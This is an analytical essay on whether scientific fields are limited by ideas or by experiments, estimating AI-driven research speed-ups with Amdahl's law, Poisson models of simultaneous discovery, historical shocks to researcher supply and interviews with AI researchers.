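# Insight bottlenecks in science: estimating how much parallel AI idea generation could speed up research

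## What it means for research to be limited by ideas

Research needs ideas and ways to try them out. An idea, or *insight*, is anything that makes a discovery possible, such as a hypothesis, a proof strategy, a design or a connection between known facts. Trying it out may take a laboratory, a telescope, a clinical trial or a lot of computing power. Some fields advance mainly when someone has the right idea, while in others researchers have plenty of ideas and wait for results.

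AI systems now generate hypotheses and proofs, and their operators can run thousands of copies at once. If ideas become plentiful, which research speeds up, and by how much? *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI outdoes people at nearly every research task that needs only a computer. Under that assumption, mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science can be done entirely by computer. Other sciences would still be limited by selection (deciding which ideas deserve a test), physical access, validation and institutional choice.

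Funders will pay for AI if they think ideas are scarce, and for laboratories and technicians if they think experiments are. Blekhman (2026), in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, warns that research funders may see AI as a way to offset cuts at the US National Institutes of Health.

### The stages of a discovery

A discovery passes through six stages. Researchers pose a question, find an idea that might answer it, select the version worth testing, test it, and verify that the result is correct or works. In the last stage, uptake, other people begin to use the result. Real projects loop back to earlier stages. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) point out in *AI in Science* that a scientist working on a design may learn something that changes the question.

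A recent case from mathematics shows how quickly the stages can go when none of them has to wait for a physical process. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on an open problem in graph theory. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Opus found a construction that solved it, after 14 failed attempts. Knuth supplied the question, Claude supplied the idea, and selection and testing happened through the failed attempts. Knuth verified the construction by writing a formal proof, and uptake began when he published it.

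Agrawal and colleagues use the search for a small-molecule drug as their running example. The question arises when a protein malfunctions and no known molecule binds to it. Researchers form an idea by combining existing knowledge to define a family of molecules that might contain one that binds, and by setting criteria for success. An AI model can then propose particular molecules, and chemists rank them, make the best and measure the binding. Verification takes trials in people, which often last years, and uptake depends on regulators and doctors. Making ideas easier to generate shortens the start of this process, but most of the waiting remains.

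### Insight-limited and experiment-limited fields

A field is *insight-limited* if more good ideas, with experiments held fixed, would speed up discovery more than additional experiments would. It is *experiment-limited* if more or faster experiments, data or instruments would help more than additional ideas. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it runs out of planes. For AI, he uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" to describe how much additional intelligence helps.

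Let R(I, E) be the rate of discovery with a supply I of good ideas and a capacity E for experiments. The definitions compare what R gains from a small increase in I with what it gains from a small increase in E. Ideas and experiments have no common unit, so the two increases should be equal either in percentage terms or in cost. Comparing equal percentage increases shows which input is in short supply. Comparing increases of equal cost is more useful to someone with money to spend, and the result shifts as AI makes ideas cheaper. Either way, the label describes a field at a given moment, because an insight-limited field that gets many more good ideas will eventually run short of experimental capacity.

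Amodei uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example of a missing idea. Amodei writes that biologists had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could repurpose it. Part of that delay was experimental, since researchers only established what the system does for bacteria in the 2000s, but the example shows that a known fact can go unused. Blekhman describes a case where practical work was more of a limit than ideas. Capable, a San Francisco startup, built a laboratory that goes from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules designs drugs. The company saved time with an in-house animal facility, pre-approved protocols and veterinarians on standby.

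The share of time researchers spend thinking is only a rough indicator of whether a field is insight-limited. It describes the average hour, while the definitions depend on what one more idea or one more experiment would add. A team may spend 5% of a project choosing a hypothesis and the other 95% testing a poor one, in which case a better hypothesis would have saved most of that time. Researchers may also spend long hours thinking because the instrument they need is busy.

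Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, to work such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. For scientists with a growing backlog, one more hypothesis of the usual quality adds little, even if they spend much of the week thinking. The survey recruited through online panels and may overrepresent heavy AI users, so the percentages are unreliable as estimates for science as a whole.

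### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out how much a program can gain when many processors share part of its work. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same arithmetic to scientific progress. Let f be the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, and k the factor by which AI speeds it up. The speed-up of the whole project, S, is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

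Here 1 − f is the time that stays as it was, and f/k is what remains of the rest.

| Share of time AI speeds up (f) | S for k = 10 | S for k = 100 | S for unlimited k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

With k = 100 and f = 0.9, the speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. With f = 0.2, it is 1/(0.8 + 0.002), or about 1.25, and further improvement in the AI would not noticeably change that. The value of f in an estimate therefore deserves more scrutiny than the value of k. Blekhman's example from biomedical research matches the top row: if literature review and hypothesis generation take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

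The formula is easy to fit to almost any conclusion. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses it to explain Amodei's forecast of a roughly tenfold acceleration in biology. If 90% of scientific labour is routine execution, which AI can speed up almost without limit, and 10% is insight that has to proceed step by step, the maximum speedup is tenfold. But Amodei reaches that number for a different reason: he expects AI to multiply the insights themselves. The matching totals are therefore not evidence for the 90:10 split, which the paper presents only as a hypothetical.

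Physical work may speed up too. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) puts the plausible upper bounds for highly advanced future systems at about 100-fold for cognitive tasks and 25-fold for physical ones, based on successes in specific and often optimized settings. At those rates, a project with 20% cognitive and 80% physical work would run 1/(0.2/100 + 0.8/25), or about 29, times faster. If physical work instead took 70% of the time and waiting that nobody can shorten, such as patient follow-up, took 10%, the project would run about 7.7 times faster.

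When we apply Amdahl's law to research, we assume that AI doesn't change a project's steps or their order. We also assume that AI produces the same ideas sooner, rather than better ideas, so each idea needs as much testing as before.

Neither holds well for research. AI adds the step of checking its output, and Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved on this checking. Better ideas can have a far larger effect by reducing the number of tests needed. In the drug-design model of Agrawal and colleagues, each test succeeds with probability γ, so a search takes 1/γ tests on average. Raising γ from 1% to 10% cuts the expected number of tests from 100 to 10. If testing fills the other 80% of the time in the project with f = 0.2, thinking falls from 0.2 to 0.002 of the original duration and testing falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The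 speed-up is then about 12, where Amdahl's law gave 1.25. The law is a good first estimate, but the actual speed-up can exceed it, especially where extra thinking can partly replace experiments.

### What counts as progress

A speed-up is the rate of progress with AI divided by the rate without it, so the number is meaningless without a stated measure of progress. The choice of measure can make a large difference. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor report that the number of papers published per year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they could find, held steady or slowed. They call this the *production-progress paradox*.

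Narayanan and Kapoor give five lines of evidence that scientific progress is slowing. The share of papers and patents that count as "disruptive" on a citation measure has fallen, leaving the number of breakthroughs roughly constant. The variety of phrases in paper titles stopped growing in the early 2000s. Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades rated the older ones about as highly as the newer ones. Of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in 1970, 90% were made in the preceding 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. Economists find that output per researcher has declined in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine. Each of these proxies has flaws. For example, the citation measure does not class the protein-structure model AlphaFold as disruptive, although its creators won a share of a Nobel Prize for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress has very clearly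 declined relative to money and people, but they are less sure about its total pace.

Their explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers, and a flood of new ones pushes attention towards work that is already famous. If they are right, generating ideas and papers faster won't relieve the bottleneck, which is scientists' limited attention. Consistent with this, cpwalker reports figures from Hao, Xu, Li and Evans showing that scientists who adopt AI methods publish 3.02 times as many papers, while the range of topics under study contracts by 4.63%. Adopters may have been more productive to begin with. Even so, counting papers alone would suggest a threefold speed-up and miss the slight narrowing of topics.

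More careful measures can also disagree. Economists often define research productivity as the growth rate of ideas divided by the number of researchers, and by that definition it has fallen in field after field. Agrawal and colleagues note that the number of new ideas per researcher can rise at the same time, because a larger stock of old ideas helps produce new ones, and they give semiconductors as an example. Opinion surveys add little here. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of their respondents expect AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field. But the respondents most often cited faster completion of research tasks, which may or may not lead to discoveries.

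### How far apart the expectations are

Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That period begins when "powerful AI" arrives, which *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) again defines as systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. His argument treats biology as fundamentally limited by insight, with perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living systems, driving more than half of all progress. He thinks more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold, since the same few people tend to make these discoveries, often on small budgets and years later than they could have. Most of the discoveries are independent, so many can proceed in parallel. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some must wait for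 the results of others.

This is an informed guess from a former biologist who also sells AI, and it relies on remembered successes. *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply from within biology published by Asimov Press, argues that the compression would require much faster experiments and better data.

The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI will have large effects within ten years. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving, and estimates a gain in total factor productivity (output for given inputs) of at most 0.66% over a decade. This estimate depends heavily on the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares it with a forecast by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula and reached a very different conclusion. Acemoglu also leaves out changes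 to the process of science because he considers them unlikely to matter on a large scale within ten years. Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that this excludes the main potential gain by assumption, and that the forecast would mislead if the benefits came in years 10 to 15. In a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu (2026) carried in Chinese translation, Acemoglu still expects AI to replace less than 5% of work outright in the next decade.

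The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's forecast is about discoveries in biology, counted from the arrival of a particular kind of AI, while Acemoglu's is about the productivity of a whole economy from 2024. Rapid discovery could coexist with modest growth for some years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but still consider 4% to 5% annual growth a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

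Agrawal and colleagues take a position between these two. They expect AI to transform the search for ideas and designs, but they also expect human judgment and slow stages such as clinical trials to limit the overall gain. Their model multiplies the productivities of four stages (questions, ideas, designs and tests), so low productivity at any stage reduces total output. The model gives the chance that a team finds a usable idea in a given period as p = 1 − e^(−βA), where β is productivity in idea generation and A is the stock of existing ideas. It then simplifies this to βA by assuming that p is small. With that simplification, a hundredfold gain in idea generation would raise output a hundredfold. The simplification fails for gains that large unless p starts very low, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A team that now finds a usable idea in 5% of periods can gain at most twentyfold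 from better idea generation, and a team that finds one in half of them can gain at most twofold.

Their point about judgment is less secure than their point about slow stages, which does not depend on how clever the AI is. They cite the ARC reasoning puzzles as an example of the challenges AI still faces, but they also report that the best scores on the ARC-AGI-2 version rose from the low single digits in 2025 to 54.2% by January 2026, against 60% for an individual human. They expected the gap to narrow further, but not to close across the wide range of domains where human judgment excels.

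An estimate for a particular field has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Choose a measure of progress, and say what AI the estimate assumes and when the clock starts.
2. Find out whether ideas or experiments hold the field back at present.
3. Work out how much discovery increases when many people or AI copies search in parallel, given how many steps must wait for the result of an earlier one.
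4. Deduct the effort lost when several searchers find the same idea.
5. Allow for mistakes in choosing which ideas to test.
6. Combine the result with the speed of the stages that AI does not accelerate.
7. Ask how long the faster pace can last once researchers have made the discoveries that were already within reach.
8. Compare the answer with what has happened in fields where AI is already at work.

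## Testing whether ideas or experiments hold a field back

Nobody can directly observe what one more idea or one more experiment would add to a field, so it has to be inferred from discoveries that came late, discoveries several people made at about the same time, sudden changes in the supply of people or tools, and researchers' reports on their own projects.

### Late discoveries

Some discoveries need only published facts, so the time between the publication of the last of those facts and the discovery is time the field spent waiting for someone to have the idea. Researchers can measure this delay by sampling a field's important discoveries and recording three dates for each: when the last necessary fact, method or instrument became available, when somebody first stated the idea, and when a test convinced other researchers. A long wait before the idea suggests a shortage of insight, and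 a long wait after it suggests a shortage of experiments or data.

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, proposed without running an experiment that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the extremities. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes the method. A researcher takes the papers on a disease, C, and the papers on a substance, A, and lists the terms, B, that appear in the titles of both. If no paper discusses A and C together, the two sets of papers may jointly imply a treatment that neither group of authors has noticed. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge" and used the same method to find a link between magnesium and migraine.

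Three years later, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, reported a double-blind trial of fish oil against olive oil in 32 patients. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack began rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. The researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 fish-oil patients with the primary form of the disease, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients with the secondary form, which accompanies another illness, did not benefit. Judging by the three dates, this looks like a clear case of a missing idea, since a 17-week trial was enough to test it once Swanson had connected the facts.

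It would have looked less clear to someone in 1985. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 to rank the concepts that the literature linked indirectly to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 141st with the least filtering and 45th with the most. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, used records up to 2003 and placed it 1,025th by number of shared terms and 1,512th by a measure of how informative those terms were. A group that worked down the best of these lists, running a trial for each candidate, would have reached fish oil on its 45th trial. Experts would have ruled out many of the others without a trial, but that selection also takes time and judgment. Wren considers indirect links extraordinarily abundant and thinks the difficulty is working out which ones are informative.

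The delay may also have done little harm to medicine. Wren searched for later work on the link and found five papers. Three were about text mining, one was the 1989 trial, and one found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's was a symptom of a different syndrome.

Hindsight also affects the software that automates Swanson's method. Bekhuis reports that developers commonly test their systems by rediscovering Swanson's own links, and suggests testing them on other well-established findings, using only literature published before a suitable date. A test of this kind for a whole field should also count the false leads that rank above each true one. A method that recovers every past discovery but ranks each one below a thousand other candidates would add little to a field that can test only ten candidates a year.

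The transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, may be an example of a late discovery in AI research. It dates from a 2017 paper, but Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Before the paper appeared, many researchers had identified attention, the design's central mechanism, as a way to train networks in parallel and pass information across longer sequences.

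Douglas had not finished writing up the argument when Patel described it. To be convincing, it would need evidence that the chips and datasets of 2015 could have trained a transformer well enough for its advantages to show, and that the field as a whole lost two years. The mathematician Terence Tao, interviewed by Patel in *Terence Tao*, thinks some other architecture could have been the first to capture language and then become the standard. In that case the two years are only the delay to one design, and the field might have made similar progress with another.

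The effect of a two-year wait for an idea depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose each advance is needed for the next and takes E years of experiments, followed by L years of waiting for the idea. Removing the wait would speed up progress by a factor of (E + L)/E. With L = 2, that factor is 2 if E is two years and 1.25 if E is eight. If the advances do not build on one another, having the ideas sooner brings a one-off gain but does not permanently change the pace.

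In the same interview, Patel asked Tao about a "deductive overhang", meaning conclusions that existing data would already support if someone knew how to draw them. This is close to what economists of research might call a *backlog*, the stock of discoveries that nobody has made but that existing knowledge and data already put within reach. Tao agreed that scientists under-explore ways to extract more information from their data, except in astronomy, where data has always been scarce. His example of a neglected source was misprints in reference lists. To study how often scientists read the papers they cite, researchers counted how often a misprint passed from one list to the next, which suggests that the author copied the reference without checking it. But Tao also doubted that generating hypotheses is still the bottleneck in science, because AI can now produce ideas with almost no effort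 and verification has not kept up.

One way to measure a backlog without relying on hindsight is to apply known techniques to a fixed list of open problems and count both the successes and the failures. Mathematicians have done this with the Erdős problems, about 1,100 questions posed by Paul Erdős. When Tao was interviewed, AI had helped to solve about 50 of them. He said that almost all of these had practically no literature, and that the solution typically combined an obscure technique with another known result. In systematic sweeps, AI tools succeeded on 1% or 2% of problems. Those rates are out of date, because AI has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem in 88 hours, but the procedure would work for any field with a list of open problems and an easy way to check answers.

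Sometimes a correct idea comes long before the evidence that could confirm it. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. Critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift during the year. They do, but they are so far away that nobody could measure the shift at the time. Even when data are available, there may be too few to show whether an idea is right. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, rested on about six data points. Johann Bode later fitted a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun to a similar number of points. It correctly predicted the distances of Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, but Neptune turned out to be far from where it predicted. If Kepler's law counts as an insight that was already available in the data, then so does Bode's rule, even though it failed.

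A sample of past discoveries also leaves out those that nobody has made yet, which may have the longest delays, so the average delay looks shorter than it is. Hindsight also makes the ideas that were missing seem easier to find than they were.

### Simultaneous discoveries

When several people independently make the same discovery, the field probably had enough people working on that problem. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions that more than one person had made independently, and concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) describes two larger collections: 264 cases from the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote on the subject in 1961, and 1,434 that the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gathered over a decade of manual searching.

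Merton and Simonton modelled the number of finders per idea with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent, random events occur. Suppose that each reachable idea has m independent finders on average, and that all the ideas are equally easy to find. The share of ideas with exactly k finders is then

P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

The share of ideas with one finder is m·e^(−m) and the share with two is (m²/2)·e^(−m), so the ratio of doubles to singles is m/2. The share with no finder is e^(−m). Historians can therefore count singles and doubles to estimate the number of missed ideas, which nobody can observe. Doubling the number of searchers doubles m, which multiplies the number of ideas found by (1 − e^(−2m)) / (1 − e^(−m)).

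| Mean finders per idea (m) | Doubles per single | Share of ideas missed | Gain from doubling the searchers | Gain from unlimited searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 95% | 1.95-fold | 20.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 61% | 1.61-fold | 2.54-fold |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 1.37-fold | 1.58-fold |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 1.05-fold | 1.05-fold |

If a field has one idea found twice for every four found once, m is 0.5. Its researchers miss 61% of the ideas within their reach, and twice as many researchers would find 1.6 times as many ideas. If three ideas are found twice for every two found once, m is 3. Researchers then miss only 5% of the ideas, and extra researchers mostly repeat each other's work.

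The value of m also depends on how long people have been looking. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, treats the proofs of a theorem as arrivals over time, measured from when researchers first conceive of the theorem. If proofs arrive at a steady rate of r per year, m after T years is rT.

New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews rates of this kind for a few fields. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 1.2% reported that someone had already anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that 2.9% of protein structures had more than one independent discoverer between 1999 and 2017. If the original finder drops an idea and the chance that someone else finds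 it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it in the next 20 years is 54–67%. In the notation above, m is about 0.5 after 20 years.

More people search for ideas that seem important. Proteins with several discoverers earned 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. New Things Under the Sun considers a 10% chance each year that an important idea is found, which would leave only a 12% chance that it goes unfound for 20 years. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only after they are found are the most likely to be missed, since few people look for them.

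Two errors can badly distort the Poisson calculation. The first is that many duplicates never enter the record, because researchers who learn that someone else has published usually stop work or change topic. With 1,000 reachable ideas and m = 1, about 368 will have one finder and 184 will have two. If half of the doubles are recorded as singles, the record will contain 92 doubles and 460 singles, a ratio of 0.2. The formula then gives m = 0.4 and a missed share of 67%, when the true share is 37%. Hill and Stein largely avoided this problem because structural biologists deposit their results in a confidential database before publication. US patent records give a simultaneous invention rate of only 0.02%, partly because they reveal such cases only where two applications led to a formal dispute.

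The other error arises when ideas differ in difficulty or popularity, and it makes a field look more thoroughly searched than it is. Suppose that 500 ideas are popular, with m = 3, and another 500 are obscure, with m = 0.05. Together they produce about 113 doubles and 98 singles. From these counts, the formula gives m = 2.3 and a missed share of 10%. The true share is 50%, because the popular ideas supply nearly all of the doubles and nearly all of the obscure ones are missed. The error hardly matters for a modest expansion, since both calculations show that doubling the searchers raises the number of finds about 1.1-fold. But with 100 times as many searchers, the field would find twice as many ideas, while the formula predicts a gain of only 11%.

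Real fields are at least this uneven. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In Merton's cases, Simonton's cases, protein structures and a new set of breakthrough papers, Li and colleagues found more heavily duplicated discoveries than a Poisson distribution would predict. They built the new set from 12,564 influential papers by grouping those that displaced the same earlier paper in later citations.

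Li and colleagues read the long tail as support for Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable. Their data don't establish this, because they contain only ideas that somebody found. Some of their pairs also aren't independent. They count the 1953 papers on DNA by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling as separate discoveries of the double helix, although Watson and Crick drew on Franklin's X-ray results.

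Few duplicates can also mean that searching takes a lot of work, whether or not ideas are scarce. Taken literally, Hill and Stein's 2.9% gives m of about 0.06, so structural biologists would have missed 94% of the structures within reach. But to find one, they had to crystallize the protein and measure how it diffracts X-rays, and thousands of extra hypotheses would not have produced the crystals. A low m is therefore evidence for an insight-limited field only where most of the work of searching is thinking, as in pure mathematics.

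### Shocks to researchers, tools and communication

Economists sometimes find an event that suddenly changed one research input for reasons unrelated to the research. They compare the affected topics or people with similar unaffected ones, before and after the event. This evidence fits the definitions of insight-limited and experiment-limited most closely, because it measures what a field gained from more of one input. Dividing the percentage change in output by the percentage change in the input makes different inputs comparable. If 10% more researchers yield 2% more discoveries, and 10% more instrument time yields 6% more, the field is experiment-limited.

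After the Soviet Union collapsed, mathematicians who had worked for decades in partial isolation from their American colleagues came to the United States with results that were new to Americans. New Things Under the Sun quotes the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stumped by a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America likely to know about it before a Soviet mathematician finally helped him. Americans began citing Soviet papers much more often.

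In a 2012 paper, the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared American mathematicians who worked in areas where Soviet mathematicians were strong with those who worked in other areas. They found that the first group became less productive after Soviet mathematicians arrived, and that the newcomers' work roughly filled the gap. The total numbers of papers and citations changed little. Mathematics depends on ideas more than almost any other science, yet adding people with new ideas did not noticeably increase its output. This is probably because universities had a limited number of posts and journals had a limited number of pages. AI copies need no posts, so the result is a poor guide to how many theorems they could prove. It is a better guide to how much of their work would be published and read, because there will still be few referees and readers.

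The result was different in chemistry in the 1930s. In a 2014 paper, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied German-Jewish chemists who fled to the United States after the Nazis came to power. Patenting by US inventors rose 31% in the émigrés' research fields relative to the fields of other German chemists. The increase came mainly from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, while established inventors became no more productive. New people could help because American chemistry had room for them, which American mathematics after 1991 apparently did not. The 31% is relative to other fields, so the gain for chemistry as a whole was smaller if the new researchers would otherwise have worked on something else.

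Fiona Murray and colleagues studied what happened when research tools suddenly became easier to access. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that relaxed patent restrictions on certain genetically engineered mice for academic researchers. They linked each type of mouse to the paper that introduced it, then compared follow-on research on mice covered by the agreements with follow-on research on other engineered mice. Research on the covered mice increased significantly, and much of the increase came from more varied lines of work. This suggests that biologists already had ideas they could not easily try. The free release of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures is a more recent example of a sudden increase in access to research tools.

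The First World War interrupted the flow of ideas between enemy countries but left most laboratories in place. New Things Under the Sun describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, who found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike with each year of the war, which suggests that the two groups were not making the same discoveries separately. This fits the low rates of rediscovery for ordinary papers. It also suggests that separate groups of researchers explore a wider range of ideas than one well-connected group, although these groups differed in training and funding as well as reading.

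The evidence from migrants and mice is an imperfect guide to the effects of AI. A chemist who emigrates brings laboratory skills and contacts as well as ideas, while an AI system may bring only ideas. The historical shocks were also small, so they show the effect of a modest increase in one input when there was enough of the others to make use of it. A field that gained a great deal from 10% more researchers might gain little from a further hundredfold increase.

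### Asking researchers

Researchers know what holds up their work, so a quick test is to ask them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each with the same skills and thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour would then rise 900-fold, while computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. The interviewees first estimated how long a real project of theirs, which had lasted at least a month, would have taken with this much labour. They then estimated the overall pace of progress.

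Most respondents said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. One reported that experiments were already queued, waiting for computing power. Forethought gives an overall range of 2 to 20 times for the speed-up, and there was little agreement among the individual answers.

| Interviewee | Progress that would normally take | Time with 900-fold labour | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
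| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 |

By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 2 from such a large increase in labour means about half of the original time is unaffected by the extra labour, and a speed-up of 20 means about 5% is. Interviewee 4 expected the speed-up to fall over a longer period, while interviewees 1 and 5 expected it to rise.

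Much of the disagreement is about how far thinking can replace computing power. Interviewee 5 expected better experimental design to speed up the experimental part of a project by 10% to 15%, while interviewee 3 expected a factor of 2 to 4. Interviewee 1 estimated a gain of 5% from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible, and interviewee 3 estimated a factor of 10. One argument for large gains was that a few experiments probably provide most of the value, so researchers who chose better would run more of them. But one interviewee thought that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another pointed out that some techniques work only at large scale, so small experiments would wrongly rule them out.

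The sample is small and biased, since it consists of five people found through the interviewers' professional networks. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. They were also imagining a situation nobody had experienced, so their descriptions of present constraints are more reliable than their forecasts. Even so, people in any field may be quicker to blame a lack of equipment than their own lack of good ideas.

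Better questions can avoid some of these problems. When asked "What is your bottleneck?", people may name whatever takes the most time. It is more useful to ask whether they would prefer 10% more researchers or 10% more experimental capacity, and what they would do with each. Interviewers can also ask how many experiments are waiting to run, how many of those the researcher expects to succeed, and which past projects failed because the hypothesis was poor. A long queue of experiments that researchers have little confidence in suggests a shortage of good ideas, even when every machine is busy.

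### When the tests disagree

Tests sometimes disagree because they cover different parts of a field. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, is limited more by talent than by computing power, though most interviewees named computing power as the main constraint on AI research overall. Another said that collecting real-world data severely limits robotics. Naming a single bottleneck for all AI research would hide these differences, so it is better to split the field by type of project, test each part, and weight the results by how much each part contributes to the chosen measure of progress.

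Another common conflict is between a field's history, which shows long waits for ideas, and its researchers, who complain of too many untested hypotheses. Both can be true if good ideas are hard to pick out from the other candidates. Fish oil was a good idea that nobody had had, on a list of at least 45 candidates. Such a field needs better selection, and a system that only lengthens the list will not help much. The growing queues of hypotheses that scientists reported to Codreanu, Imas and colleagues fit this description. One way to check is to show experts a sample of the untested hypotheses, without saying where each one came from, and ask how many they would pay to test. If they would pay to test most of them, experimental capacity is the constraint.

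A field can also have few duplicate discoveries and still gain little from extra researchers, as may have happened in American mathematics after 1991. In that case, the Poisson calculation suggests that many ideas remain unfound, while the shock study shows that adding people helps little. Something else must be scarce, such as posts, funds or readers' attention, and anyone estimating the speedup from AI should state whether AI would face the same limit.

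A shock study deserves more weight than the other evidence if it is recent and covers the same field and the same input, because it measures an actual response. An old shock study of a different field deserves less weight than a careful set of interviews. A funder who cannot find a suitable shock can create one by randomly assigning groups to receive either more experimental capacity or more help with generating and choosing hypotheses, at equal cost. Within a few years the results would show which produced more discoveries, at least for an increase of that size.

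If the evidence doesn't settle whether ideas or experiments hold the field back, an estimate should report the speed-up for each case. If AI makes its share of the work 100 times faster, and that share is equally likely to be 20% or 90% of a project's time, the speed-up is either 1.25 or 9.2, with an average of about 5.2. Averaging the two shares first and putting 55% into Amdahl's law gives only 2.2.

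## How discovery grows with the number of parallel searchers

*Parallel search* means that many people or AI copies work on a problem at the same time. Ten thousand searchers may find an answer thousands of times sooner than one, or no sooner. The speedup depends on whether they need any solution, the best of many ideas, or a sequence of steps that build on each other. The simplest calculations assume that searchers work independently and that the group recognises a good idea when it has one.

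### Finding any solution

A mathematician who wants to settle a conjecture needs only one proof that works. If each searcher succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent searchers succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If N = 1,000 searchers work independently and each has a probability p = 0.001 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Such groups average one success each, but some have two or more, so others (about 37%) have none.

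If each try takes a day and the group keeps trying until someone succeeds, the average wait is 1/P days.

| Searchers (N), with p = 0.001 | Chance of success in a day | Average wait | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 days | 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 days | 95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 days | 632 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1 day | 1,000 |

If N searchers work in parallel and each try succeeds with probability p, the speed-up is almost proportional to N while N is well below 1/p. It levels off at 1/p because no group can finish in less time than one try takes. Parallel search can therefore speed up discovery most when each try is unlikely to succeed.

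Coordination can improve on these figures. If exactly one of 1,000 possible approaches works, 1,000 searchers who each pick an approach at random have the same 63% chance of finding it. If they divide the approaches among themselves, they are certain to succeed. Random picking does worse because many searchers pick the same approaches. This is an example of *duplication*, the effort lost when parallel searchers find the same idea.

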